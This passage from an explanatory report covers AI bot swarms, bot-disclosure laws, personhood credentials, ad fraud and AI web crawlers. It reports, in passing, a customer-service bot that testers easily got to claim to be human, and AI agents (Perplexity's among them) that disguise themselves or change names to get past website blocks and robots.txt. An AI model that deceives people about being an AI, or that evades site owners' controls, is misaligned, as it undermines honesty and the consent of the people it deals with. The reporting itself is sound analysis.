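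The coordination test relies on accounts being more alike than chance would explain, so it would be weaker against accounts with their own slang, photographs and posting hours, which might share no links at all. Schroeder and colleagues are most concerned about false consensus. People judge opinions partly by how many others seem to hold them, and one operator could run a thousand apparently independent accounts. Swarms could also harass journalists until they withdraw from public life, or fill the web with text that future language models would learn from.

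The evidence for large effects is weak so far, as the article partly acknowledges. It describes the harms as conditional and doesn't measure how many swarms exist. It also cites a study of Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the material and the researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people ran that campaign by hand, which limited how quickly they could test and revise messages. That is a good reason to expect AI campaigns to be cheaper and more adaptable, but it doesn't show that they will change many minds.

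The first remedy Schroeder and colleagues propose is continuous monitoring for unusual coordination, with public audits. They expect attackers to adapt, so the aim is to make manipulation harder. Because monitoring looks at behaviour, the platform doesn't have to decide which posts are true. But real protest movements also coordinate in sudden bursts, and a bot swarm could learn to imitate them. Schroeder and colleagues suggest testing detectors on simulated swarms, which should help as long as the simulations resemble what attackers do.

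They also propose optional "AI shields", which would label posts likely to come from a swarm and let each user hide them. A wrong label would harm a person less than losing an account would, but with the 95% detector and few bots, half of the labelled accounts would still belong to people. Swarms could also file false reports to get their opponents labelled. The article therefore recommends that platforms promptly disclose when they flag an account and let its owner dispute the flag.

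Counter-propaganda by openly labelled "defensive agents" looks like the riskiest proposal. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that a government could use such agents to suppress dissent, and that too many of them would drown out the people they were meant to protect. They would allow these agents only under independent oversight and only after someone had verified the manipulation.

The economic remedies seem more promising because they change what operators and platforms stand to gain. Platforms could refuse to pay for content that swarms spread, give synthetic engagement less weight in rankings, and publish audited figures for bot traffic. Regulators could bar platforms that don't comply from advertising markets or app stores. A small subscription fee would work even if platforms couldn't detect bots. At $1 a month, a person pays $12 a year, while an operator with 10,000 accounts pays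 $120,000. This is the entry fee from the theory of cheap identity, and it likewise deters poor users before it deters a government. Schroeder and colleagues also want an international observatory to collect evidence and publish verified incident reports, which might at least provide the missing measurements.

### Duties to disclose

In July 2019, California became the first US state to require that some bots be disclosed. Section 17941 of its Business and Professions Code prohibits passing off a bot as human to people in California in order to deceive them about the content of a message and so encourage a purchase or influence a vote. Operators who clearly disclose the bot are not liable.

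Each of these conditions narrows the law. It doesn't cover a bot that stirs up anger about immigration without trying to influence a vote or sell anything. It also doesn't cover an account where a person writes a good share of the posts, because it defines a bot as an account whose actions are all or nearly all automated. A prosecutor also has to prove intent, which means finding the operator first. Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) notes that the law exempts the platforms, which are best placed to find operators. According to Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019), members of the public can't sue under the law, and fines go up to $2,500 per violation. No enforcement case has become well known, and nobody appears to have measured whether the law reduced the number of hidden bots.

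The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have required every bot to disclose itself before any interaction and to answer truthfully when asked. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objected that such a broad duty would violate the constitutional right to free speech, since some chatbots deliver what a person wrote. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the bill would leave bots free to say anything else, and that courts generally treat disclosure rules more leniently than limits on speech. It also argued that a language model's output is further removed from any person's expression than a script is. The committee's amendments narrowed the bill to bots that operate without human oversight and that someone could mistake for a person. The bill stalled in committee in August 2025.

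The committee's analysis also describes a customer service bot from Bland AI. Its instructions were to disclose that it was an AI, but testers easily got it to claim to be human. Even an operator who means to comply with a duty to disclose therefore depends on how well the model follows instructions.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list AI bots on social networks among the systems covered. They add that an AI agent should also disclose whom it is acting for, which would give people somebody to complain to. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

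Providers must also put machine-readable marks in the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate. EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* explains that systems already on the market in August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters such as politics or health must label it visibly, unless a person has reviewed its substance and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

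Much of the activity of hidden bots still falls outside these rules. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI applies to AI systems capable of a two-way exchange, so it probably doesn't cover a script that only reposts. Reposting was the main activity of Twitter's hidden bots. The labelling duty doesn't apply to individuals acting in a purely personal capacity, so a political consultant would have to label a realistic fake video but a volunteer would not. Platforms that only host the material have no duties under the article, though the European Commission encourages them to keep labels added by others.

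Disclosure rules mostly affect operators who have a reputation to protect. They are still useful, because companies will probably run a large share of AI agents, and their disclosures leave platforms fewer accounts to investigate. But an operator who wants to deceive can build an unlabelled bot with a freely available model and break the law from abroad. Four months is too short to judge what Article 50 has changed.

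### Proving that someone is a person

Platforms can also ask people to prove that they are human. *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 X introduced a test of whether a person is running a suspect profile. Using such a test after a bot detector can greatly reduce wrongful removals. If 99% of people and 10% of bots passed, X would remove about five of the 475 people and 428 of the 475 bots that the detector flagged when bots were rare. An operator could still pass the test in person and hand the account back to a program. The check is also too new for a useful before-and-after comparison.

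Personhood credentials would let people prove in advance that they are human without revealing who they are. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed them in *Personhood credentials*, a paper whose authors included employees of OpenAI and Microsoft. A later study, also called *Personhood Credentials* (2025), describes three parties: a user, an issuer and the website or other service that requests proof.

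The issuer, which might be a government office or a company, checks that an applicant is a real person who hasn't already enrolled. Some systems do this with an iris scan. The person keeps the credential on a device. When a website requires proof, the device sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that the person holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The system can also produce a different fixed pseudonym for each site, much like the once-per-community certificate that Friedman and Resnick recommended, so two sites can't tell they have the same visitor.

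Schroeder and colleagues support stronger proof of identity but list serious problems with it. Millions of people online have no identity documents, and using biometric scans instead creates a privacy risk. Thieves can hijack verified accounts. Rules that require real names endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. To address these problems, Schroeder and colleagues propose letting verified people post anonymously, rechecking them periodically, and using cryptography to protect their privacy.

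These measures address some objections better than others. A zero-knowledge proof keeps a dissident's name from the website, but the issuer may still know who enrolled, and a dissident may have good reason to avoid an office run by their own government. Letting people choose among several independent issuers would help, but one person might then collect several credentials. Repeated checks limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential, but they burden people who found the first check difficult. None of these measures helps people whom no issuer will accept.

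Making the credential voluntary doesn't fully solve the problem of exclusion. Of the 10,000 accounts in the example, 6,000 are bots. If 90% of the 4,000 people get a credential, the other 400 are grouped with all the bots, and about 94% of the accounts without a credential are bots. A platform would be tempted to hide the whole group. The more people join a voluntary scheme, the worse it becomes to be left out, and those left out are likely to include people without documents and people with the most to fear from being identified.

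People can also lend or sell their credentials. An operator who wants 10,000 accounts on one site would have to find 10,000 willing people, which is much harder than opening 10,000 email addresses but perhaps not impossible where a few dollars is a day's pay. A credential also shows only that an account has a human owner, who could let an AI agent post from it all day. Even if credentials kept bots from holding most of the accounts, bots could still write most of the posts unless the platform also limited how much each person can post.

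## Ad auctions, their bidding programs and their fake audiences

People run hidden bots on social networks mainly for influence. In online advertising, a bot can earn money for its operator just by loading a page.

### From page load to payment

When a reader opens a news article, the browser sends the site an internet address and a user agent, a line of text that names the browser. A declared bot gives its own name there instead. The site's software passes the empty ad slot to a supply-side platform, which sells it for the site. That platform sends a bid request, which describes the slot and the visitor, to several demand-side platforms, which buy for advertisers. Each demand-side platform checks its clients' instructions before it bids.

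| Participant | Acts for | How it usually earns money |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Itself | The price of each view or click, minus the platforms' shares |
| Supply-side platform | The website | A share of each sale |
| Demand-side platform | The advertiser | A share of what the advertiser spends |
| Media agency | The advertiser | Fees, often tied to spending |
| Verification company | The advertiser, the website or both | A small fee per thousand ads |

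Verification companies try to establish whether a person saw the ad. The two main ones that work for advertisers are DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS). They can check before or after the bid. A pre-bid filter flags suspicious slots so that the demand-side platform can avoid bidding on them, but it relies on the bid request, which comes from the seller's side and may be incomplete. *Explaining post-bid verification* (Rijo, 2026) cites DoubleVerify's research on article pages of the 100 largest US news publishers. In more than a third of the auctions, the request included the site's domain but not the page.

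A post-bid check runs inside the ad itself, on the visitor's device. It has much more information to use, but by then the advertiser has bought the view, so the remedy is a refund. According to Google's *Filtering invalid traffic to ensure quality*, advertisers never buy the traffic that Google filters out before the bid, and Google credits them for invalid traffic that it finds later.

### When winners paid their own bid

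Bidding programs were competing in ad auctions before most of these intermediaries existed. In 1997, a company later called Overture began auctioning the ads beside search results. Advertisers bid for a keyword such as "Hawaii", and the highest bidder's link appeared at the top. Each advertiser paid its latest bid whenever somebody clicked its link, and could change that bid at any time.

*Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) uses an example to show why bids didn't settle under this rule. The top slot gets 200 clicks an hour and the second gets 100. Advertisers A, B and C value a click at $10, $4 and $2. C won't pay more than $2, so B can secure the second slot by bidding $2.01, and A takes the top slot with $2.02. B can now double its clicks for two cents more per click, so it bids $2.03. A answers with $2.04, and so on.

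The top slot is worth 200 × (4 − b) dollars an hour to B at a price of b dollars. The second slot at $2.01 is worth 100 × 1.99, or $199. The two are equal when b is almost exactly $3, so once A bids $3.00, B does better by dropping back to $2.01. A then drops to $2.02, and the cycle restarts. The search engine's income from the two slots swings between about $605 and $899 an hour.

The search engine earns less if A has a fast bidding program while B and C change their bids by hand once a day. A's program would quickly beat any higher bid that B could afford, so bidding more than $2.01 would only raise B's own price. The search engine then earns at most $2.02 a click, however much A and B value the clicks. The fastest participant had a large advantage, as in the speed race on stock exchanges, so advertisers spent money on bidding software that did not improve the ads.

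Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, found bidding cycles in Overture's records, which covered every bid in 1,000 of its top keyword markets from June 2002 to June 2003. For most keywords, most of the time, bids climbed gradually and then fell suddenly. Overture had made this worse by supplying bidding software. An advertiser entered a maximum price, and the program raised the bid a cent at a time to win a higher position, then cut it whenever a lower bid would keep the same position. The advertiser who valued the top slot most held it only about half the time.

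It is less clear that the cycles cost Overture money. Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated that honest bidding would have raised revenue by at least 7% for keywords with ten or more bidders. Across all keywords, they estimated by the same method that it would have lowered revenue by about a third on average. They gave more weight to the popular keywords because the number of bidders was growing. They also treated each advertiser's highest bid in a week as the most it would pay, which probably makes all their estimates of revenue under honest bidding too low.

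### Paying the next bid

In February 2002, Google introduced a different rule, which Overture later adopted. Each advertiser pays the next-highest bid, plus a cent, instead of its own. If A, B and C bid $10, $4 and $2, then A pays about $4 a click and B about $2, and the search engine earns about $1,000 an hour. Neither A nor B has a reason to change its bid. A can't save money by bidding a cent less, because its price depends on B's bid, and B would have to pay $10 a click to take the top slot.

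The search engines also restricted the programs directly. Edelman and colleagues mention that bidding software needed the search engine's authorisation, and that Yahoo! limited how often software could change a bid but set no limit for people bidding by hand. Edelman and Ostrovsky doubted that allowing only a few changes a day would stop the manoeuvring. It could also keep advertisers from responding to real changes in demand, or make collusion easier. The new payment rule removes the reason for the cycle in the example, which a rate limit only slows.

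The new rule didn't make honest bidding the best strategy, though. Suppose the second slot gets 199 clicks instead of 100. If A bids its true value of $10, it wins the top slot and gains 200 × (10 − 4), or $1,200 an hour. If it bids $3, it gets the second slot at $2 a click and gains 199 × (10 − 2), or $1,592. Advertisers also still have reason to watch each other. B can raise its bid to just below A's, which makes A pay more and costs B nothing. *Empirical Price Modeling for Sponsored Search* (2007) found more of this "jamming" in real auctions than a model with independent bids would predict.

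Economists already knew of a rule, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, that makes honest bidding the best strategy. It charges each advertiser for the losses it causes other bidders. In the original example, A pushes B down from 200 clicks to 100, which costs B $400, and pushes C off the page, which costs C $200. A would therefore pay $600 an hour rather than $800. This is the corrective fee from the crowding model, applied to slots on a page. Edelman and colleagues suggest that search engines kept the simpler rule because the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism is hard to explain to advertisers and might have lowered revenue.

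Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the top ad for ten keywords on Google and Yahoo! about every seven minutes for 12 days in 2005 to see whether bidding had settled down. The median time before the top ad changed was 14 minutes on both sites. That figure exaggerates the instability, because keywords whose top ad changed often contribute more periods to the median. When each keyword is measured separately, seven of the ten had a median of 21 minutes or less on Google, but only three did on Yahoo!, where Travelocity held the top position for "car rent" throughout. The researchers could see the rankings but not the bids, so some changes may have had technical causes.

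### How bots earn money from ads

A better payment rule doesn't ensure that people see the ads. The simplest fraud is to set up a website, sell its ad slots and send bots to visit. Fraudsters can earn more by passing off their pages as those of a well-known newspaper, because advertisers pay more to appear in one.

Aleksandr Zhukov faked an audience for online ads on a large scale between 2014 and 2016, in a scheme called Methbot. According to *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, 2021), his company posed as an advertising network and took payment for placing ads on websites. Instead, more than 2,000 rented servers loaded the ads on blank pages that were falsely labeled as belonging to over 6,000 real publishers, including The New York Times. Programs on the servers simulated mouse movements, stopped videos midway and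 appeared to be logged in to Facebook.

Zhukov also leased more than 765,000 internet addresses, about 380 for each server, and falsely registered them under the names of major American internet providers. This could make a rack of machines in Dallas look like thousands of households. Advertisers and other companies paid more than $7 million for views that never happened, and Zhukov kept over $4.8 million of it. Police arrested him in Bulgaria in 2018, and he received a ten-year sentence in November 2021, almost five years after the scheme ended.

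The same indictment covered a second scheme, 3ve. Crowell & Moring's *Is This the "3ve" of the Digital Ad Fraud Age?* reports that the indictment charged eight people with taking more than $35 million through the two schemes together. The Record's *"King of fraud" sentenced to 10 years in prison* describes a botnet that ran partly on infected devices, and says the FBI, Google and 20 other companies dismantled it. Infected home computers are harder to filter out than rented servers because their addresses belong to households. Convictions remain rare, and DoubleVerify (2025), which helped with the case, calls Zhukov's one of the only successful convictions of a digital ad fraudster.

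### Lists of authorised sellers

Methbot worked partly because buyers had no easy way to check who was allowed to sell a newspaper's ad slots. In 2017, the IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising, introduced ads.txt, a public text file on a website that names the companies authorised to sell the site's ad space. A platform offered a slot on a newspaper's site can look up the newspaper's file and refuse to bid if the seller isn't listed. Most large publishers that sell ads this way now have such a file. Like robots.txt, the file can't block anything by itself, so it works only if buyers check it.

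The list covers only sellers, so an authorised company can still sell views from bots that visit the real newspaper's site. A publisher that lists dozens of resellers also gives a fraudster dozens of places to try to open an account. Anybody can also publish a valid list for their own worthless site. AdExchanger's *Adalytics* mentions more than 2,100 AI-generated recipe sites that used invented author profiles and carried automated ads.

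A seller's history with past buyers could reveal more. *Pixalate flags apps and sites hit by ad fraud clawbacks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Pixalate, a fraud detection company, now gives platforms a monthly record of which apps and sites have faced buyer disputes in the past 12 months. The record covers over 17.5 million apps and sites and 745 exchanges. Sharing it should make it harder for a seller with a bad reputation on one exchange to start again on another. But a new site has no record, so the problem of easily created identities remains.

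### The audit of March 2025

Estimates of how common bots are on social media depend on detectors that make mistakes. *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, published by the ad analytics company Adalytics on 28 March 2025, instead used the records of three known bots. Every ad in those records had gone to a program, so Adalytics didn't have to guess which visitors were people.

The first bot belonged to HTTP Archive, which studies how websites work. It visits millions of pages a month from Google's data centres and identifies itself with a label that has been on the industry's list of known bots since 2013. The second belonged to URLScan.io, which checks suspicious links and generally poses as an ordinary browser. The third came from an unnamed company and also posed as a person. The records included the ads' code, which often showed which platforms had handled the sale and sometimes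 suggested that the advertiser had paid for a bot filter.

Adalytics found that ads from thousands of brands had been served to bots over at least five years. Some were US Navy ads whose code referred to DoubleVerify's bot avoidance service. IAS's tool for publishers labelled as human 17% of visits by bots that declared themselves and 77% of visits by bots that didn't. On one page in 2023, the tool correctly flagged a bot, but an ad loaded anyway.

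The 17% is the more troubling figure, because catching a declared bot requires little more than reading the user agent, where it identifies itself. PPC Land quotes Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who reviewed the findings, comparing the task to telling a person from a sock puppet holding a sign that says "I am a sock puppet". However, the verification companies may not always receive the user agent. The advertising standard recommends including it in a bid request but doesn't necessarily require it, and AdExchanger quotes a buyer who said that one large demand-side platform couldn't filter on it in real time.

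Some websites blocked bots without help from a verification company. When Adalytics set an ordinary browser to identify itself as HTTP Archive's bot, several sites blocked it and showed no ads. The Arena Group, which runs some of these sites, said that bots made 25–30% of its visits, and sometimes over 40%. It believed that refusing to sell ads on those visits cost it nothing in the long run, because advertisers would trust it more.

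The verification companies objected. Integral Ad Science called the claims unsubstantiated and misleading. DoubleVerify replied that over 90% of the examples came from URLScan, a bot that doesn't declare itself as one, and that 62 of the 115 examples it reviewed showed no sign of its measurement tags. Its main argument was that an advertiser doesn't necessarily pay for an ad that a bot loads, because DoubleVerify removes such views from the billable count afterwards. Google made the same point and added that it sometimes lets an ad load so that fraudsters won't learn that it has spotted them. The Media Rating Council, which accredits ad measurement companies, confirmed that it requires filtering after an ad has loaded but doesn't require filtering before the bid, which it discourages in several cases.

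These replies are good evidence that the audit can't measure the advertisers' losses. Adalytics itself says it draws no conclusion about scale or about which company was at fault. Its records contain only bots, so they can't show what share of all ads goes to bots. DoubleVerify says that under 0.3% of views may involve routine bots that it can't filter before the bid because of technical limits.

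But the replies don't explain why advertisers should pay for a pre-bid filter that misses openly declared bots. Some buyers told AdExchanger that they spend millions of dollars a year on such filters, whether or not they later get refunds for the ads. Outsiders also can't check either side's account of the bills. Adalytics said its clients' invoices suggested that they had paid for bot views, but its published results came only from public data. DoubleVerify says it detected every view among the examples for which it still held the full data.

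DoubleVerify sued Adalytics, which sells a competing service, in May 2025. MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge allowed claims of false advertising and defamation to go ahead. At this stage the judge had to assume that DoubleVerify's allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the audit was wrong. According to a legal blog's summary, *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor* (2026), the judge gave weight to the remark about invoices, which readers could take to apply to DoubleVerify.

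A DoubleVerify shareholder has alleged, in a suit described by PPC Land, that the company overbilled its customers for ads served to declared bots. That allegation is also unproven. Either case might eventually make the billing records public. Until then, other would-be auditors risk being sued if they publish this kind of research.

### How much money is at stake

Estimates of total losses vary too much to be very useful. Crowell & Moring report that experts put ad fraud in 2017 at $6.5 billion to $65 billion, or between 3% and 31% of the world's spending on digital ads. Even the figures for Methbot, which went through a trial, don't agree. MediaPost's *'Methbot' Digital Ad Fraudster Gets 10-Year Prison Term* says the scheme sold $3 million to $5 million of ads a day. At that rate it would have passed the prosecutors' total of $7 million within three days, yet it ran for more than two years.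 The prosecutors may have counted only the losses they could prove, but that might not explain such a large gap.

A South African estimate shows how such totals are calculated. Mawson (2026), in *SA advertisers lose up to R12bn a year to ad fraud*, reports a range of R2.8 billion to R12 billion from TruthsetsOnline.com, which analyses ad traffic. The company started with a digital ad market of R35–40 billion, assumed that automated sales make up 40–50% of it, and applied the share of waste it had found in its own analyses of local campaigns, commonly 20–60%. Multiplying the three low numbers gives R2.8 billion, and multiplying the three high ones gives R12 billion.

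The company's co-founder said he couldn't claim that those campaigns represented the industry. Businesses that already suspect a problem are probably more likely to have their ads analysed, which would push the estimate up. Many such totals also come from companies that sell protection against fraud.

### Who gains from counting a bot as a person

Suppose an advertiser pays $10 per thousand views, of which the website keeps $7 and the platforms $3. The advertiser also pays a verification company 10 cents per thousand for a pre-bid filter. Out of a million views, 200,000 are by bots. If the filter catches them all, the advertiser saves $2,020, the website loses $1,400 and the platforms lose $600. The verification company loses the other $20 because, as Adalytics notes from an industry guide, pre-bid fees apply only to winning bids.

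The platforms may lose less than this, because an advertiser with a fixed budget would spend the $2,000 on other views and the platforms would take their share of that. But a platform that filters more strictly than its competitors may lose that spending to them. An intermediary paid by volume can still have good reasons to remove bots, such as keeping its clients or avoiding lawsuits. These reasons are strongest when clients can tell how many bots it missed, which they usually can't.

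Even an advertiser's own staff may not want to know which views came from bots, because bot views make a campaign look bigger and cheaper. Jay Friedman, who runs the ad agency Goodway Group, told AdExchanger that companies typically don't hold their marketing departments accountable for wasted views, and that agencies can blame the verification company when a bad report comes out. The Media Rating Council's accreditation rules divide responsibility further. AdExchanger reports that the council treats flagging a bot and deciding whether to bid as separate matters, so one company can correctly identify a bot, another can buy the view anyway, and each can blame the other.

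The count also depends on how doubtful cases are treated. A verification company might receive enough information to judge only 85 of 100 views. Rijo explains that under the Media Rating Council's standard, accredited companies must report views they can't judge as unknown and may not assume that they are valid. This rule keeps a company from improving its results by collecting less information.

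The newest checks still depend on intermediaries. In September 2026, BidSwitch, which connects more than 200 advertising platforms, began offering its sellers free audits by Adalytics (Rijo, 2026, *BidSwitch opens Adalytics bidstream audits to supply partners at no cost*). The audits are optional, so the sellers with the most to hide can decline, and BidSwitch earns money from routing the traffic that the audits examine. In November, Google started showing advertisers an estimate of how much its filters had saved them and how much it had credited back (Osmundson, 2026, *Google Ads Rolls Out New Invalid Traffic Overview Card*). Advertisers would still need an independent check to find out how much invalid traffic Google missed.

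AI agents will make the count harder to define and harder to get right. Advertisers usually consider a program's visit worthless, but an agent comparing flights for someone may have a real customer behind it. An airline might pay to show that agent its fares, though probably not to show it a video of a beach. Several such agents identify themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, so a filter that relies on the user-agent string would count them as people.

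## Web crawlers under voluntary rules, blocking and payment

*'Bots have now passed human traffic online,' Cloudflare boss laments* (Tyson, 2026) reports that bots made 57.5% of requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network in early June 2026. Few organisations can see as much of the web as Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of the world's websites. But it also sells tools for blocking and charging bots, so it benefits when website owners worry about bots. On an earnings call, the company's finance chief predicted that there would be 1,000 times as much bot traffic as human traffic (*Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"*, TechSpot, 2026).

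### What the 57.5% counts

A request is a message a browser or bot sends to a server to get one file. The 57.5% covers only requests for HTML, the file that holds a page's text and layout. It excludes images, video, email and most phone app activity, and each request counts the same regardless of the page's length.

An AI assistant can make hundreds of requests to answer one question. If it splits a question about cameras into ten searches and opens 20 results from each, it fetches 200 pages. Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026) suggests that a person comparing cameras might open five pages. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, blamed such agents for bot traffic overtaking human traffic, which he had not expected until 2027.

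Cloudflare's earlier data cast doubt on both the date and the cause. In *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review*, Belson (2025) reports that non-AI bots led people by as much as 25 percentage points in HTML requests in early June 2025. People therefore made at most 37.5% of requests at that point, and bots made at least 62.5%, a larger share than a year later. On 2 December 2025, people still made only 47%. Unless Cloudflare has changed how it counts, bots had the majority well before June 2026.

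Declared AI bots other than Google's made only 4.2% of HTML requests in 2025. Most of their crawling was for training models, and this was still true in the third quarter of 2026, when fetching for individual users made up less than 4% of AI crawling, according to TechnologyChecker. The true share is probably higher because that figure leaves out agents that pass as ordinary browsers, but nobody has shown that agents are the reason automated requests outnumber human ones.

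In later figures for the broader measure, which covers requests for every type of file, bots made 33.2% of requests in the second quarter of 2026 and 35.5% in the third, up from 30.1% a year earlier. Some of the latest rise may not be real. The bot share jumped by about two points on 24 September, with similar jumps in the United States, Germany and Singapore on the same day, and TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare had changed what it classifies as a bot.

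### A request to stay away

Website owners have used robots.txt since 1994 to tell crawlers what they may fetch. A short file might read:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Crawl-delay: 30
```

In the first two lines, the site owner asks GPTBot, which collects training material for OpenAI, to stay off the whole site. In the other two, the owner asks every other bot to wait 30 seconds between pages. Belson calls such lines a "keep out" sign, because the server will still send the page to a bot that ignores them.

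Search engines had a good reason to follow websites' crawling rules because they needed the websites' cooperation, and the websites wanted the visitors that search engines sent. AI companies send far fewer visitors. TechnologyChecker reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Google crawled about five pages for each visitor it sent, while OpenAI crawled 309, Anthropic 988 and Perplexity 1,083. These ratios miss visitors whose browser or app doesn't report where they came from, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A website that gets almost no visitors from a crawler has little reason to cooperate with it, so the company running the crawler has less reason to follow the website's rules.

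### Which crawlers obey

The most detailed test comes from Duke University. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) studied 130 bots that gave their names while visiting 36 of the university's websites over 40 days. On one busy site, they also changed robots.txt every two weeks. After a baseline period, they asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, then to visit only one folder, and finally to stay off the site.

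On average, bots complied with the delay 62% of the time, with the one-folder rule 31% of the time and with the total ban 26% of the time. Compliance varied widely between crawlers.

| Bot | Operator | Promises to obey | 30-second delay | One folder only | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 63% | 31% | 100% |
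| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| Headless Chrome | Various | Unknown | 4% | 28% | 1% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules. This may partly reflect how they measured compliance. A bot that visited only once counted as respecting the requested crawl delay, and many bots were already slow enough before the rule was introduced. Under the total ban, they measured compliance as the share of a bot's requests that went to robots.txt, so a bot that obeyed by never returning had no requests to count.

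Applebot's 4% may reflect Apple's published policy, which says that Applebot follows the rules for Googlebot when a robots.txt file names Googlebot but not Applebot. The university exempted eight crawlers, including Googlebot, from the two bans, so Applebot may have been following Apple's policy while breaking the rule as the researchers understood it.

During each of the two bans, 15 of 47 bots didn't open robots.txt, the file that contains a site's rules for crawlers. Fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file at least once a week, so changes to it may take a long time to have any effect. Some apparent violations came from impostors using the name of a bot that follows the rules.

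Kim and colleagues cite a smaller study of seven AI crawlers. Six had promised to obey robots.txt and did so, while the seventh, Bytespider, had made no promise and didn't obey. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) describes earlier research in which the major AI crawlers generally complied. Both findings fit the Duke results fairly well. Large companies that name their crawlers mostly respect a total ban, and compliance is weakest among anonymous bots, whose operators have no reputation to lose.

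### Costs to the people who host

The number of visits a crawler makes is a poor guide to the load it puts on a site. In the Duke data, Applebot made about 118,000 visits and downloaded 0.21 gigabytes. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question, made about 3,000 visits and downloaded 0.98 gigabytes. Crawlers likewise account for a far larger share of the load on Wikimedia's servers than of its pageviews.

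Wikimedia has engineers and spare capacity, but many open-source software projects run their websites with volunteers and a few servers. Tech Times mentions that the programmers Drew DeVault and Gergely Orosz have complained about AI crawlers that ignore robots.txt. Some projects have responded by making each visitor's computer solve a puzzle before a page loads. Anubis, a free program that does this, has spread widely among them since 2025.

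The puzzle uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of digits that nobody can predict without running the function. The server sends some random text, and the visitor's browser has to find a number to put after it so that the resulting string starts with, say, four zeros. Each digit has 16 possible values, so this takes 16⁴, or about 65,000, attempts on average. The server can check the answer by running the function once. It then gives the browser a pass that lets it skip the puzzle for a while.

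A person may wait a second or so while their browser solves the puzzle. A crawler that pretends to be a million different visitors has to solve a million puzzles. At one second each, that takes about 278 hours of processor time, which costs only about $11 at four cents an hour. The puzzles probably work mainly because many crawlers can't run the code, but operators who want the pages badly enough can fix that. People with old phones wait longest, and people who have turned off JavaScript may not get in.

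Kim and colleagues also mention tarpits, which feed unwanted crawlers an endless supply of fake pages. A tarpit wastes the crawler's time but also uses some of the host's capacity, and it can trap an archive's crawler as easily as an AI company's.

### Perplexity and the user's agent

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of "stealth crawling". Cloudflare had set up new websites, barred all bots in robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. When it asked Perplexity about the sites, the answers still included their content. Cloudflare said Perplexity's bots were changing their names and network routes to get past blocks, and removed the company from its list of verified bots.

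Perplexity called the report a publicity stunt and, according to Axios' *The web's bot-versus-bot future*, argued that the programs were AI agents helping individual users. This defence has some merit, because nobody expects a browser to check robots.txt before opening a page its user requested. If the same person asks an assistant to read the page aloud or summarise it, it isn't obvious why the website should be able to refuse.

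A website owner could answer that the assistant's user never sees the ads that pay for the page, and that a million such users put as much load on the site as any crawler. The owner has a stronger complaint about agents that pose as Chrome, because the website can't then decide whether to let them in. It can make that decision about an agent that identifies itself, even if the developer argues that robots.txt doesn't apply. But if websites turn away every agent that identifies itself, developers have a strong reason to stop identifying their agents.

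Cloudflare has since moved part of the way towards Perplexity's position. In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker separate agents acting for a person from crawlers that build search indexes or collect training material, and note that agents often have "a human waiting on the other end". But they announced that new customers' sites would block agents by default on pages with ads, so the website still decides whether to admit them.

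Amazon took a similar dispute to court in November 2025. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent that can shop on Amazon while logged in to a customer's account. Amazon objected that the agent didn't identify itself, and Perplexity argued that it was entitled to act for a customer who had asked it to. In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, reasoning that the agent needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month. The case concerns private accounts, so even a final win for Amazon might not settle whether an agent may read a public page that robots.txt places off limits.

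### Signed requests

Rules for named bots work only if the names are genuine, and any program can copy another's name. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare*, reports that the largest "AI crawler" on his own website was a program searching for passwords and keys under a nonprofit's name. Anyone who judged the nonprofit by that website's traffic records would have wrongly blamed it for the attack.

A standard called Web Bot Auth identifies a bot by a signature instead of its name. The bot's operator creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The bot uses the secret key to sign each request, and the website, or a company such as Cloudflare, checks the signature against the published key. An impostor can copy the bot's name but can't produce a valid signature without the secret key.

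Among the products in the *AI Agent Index*, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Cloudflare also verifies bots by their internet addresses, so a bot can be on its verified list without signing its requests.

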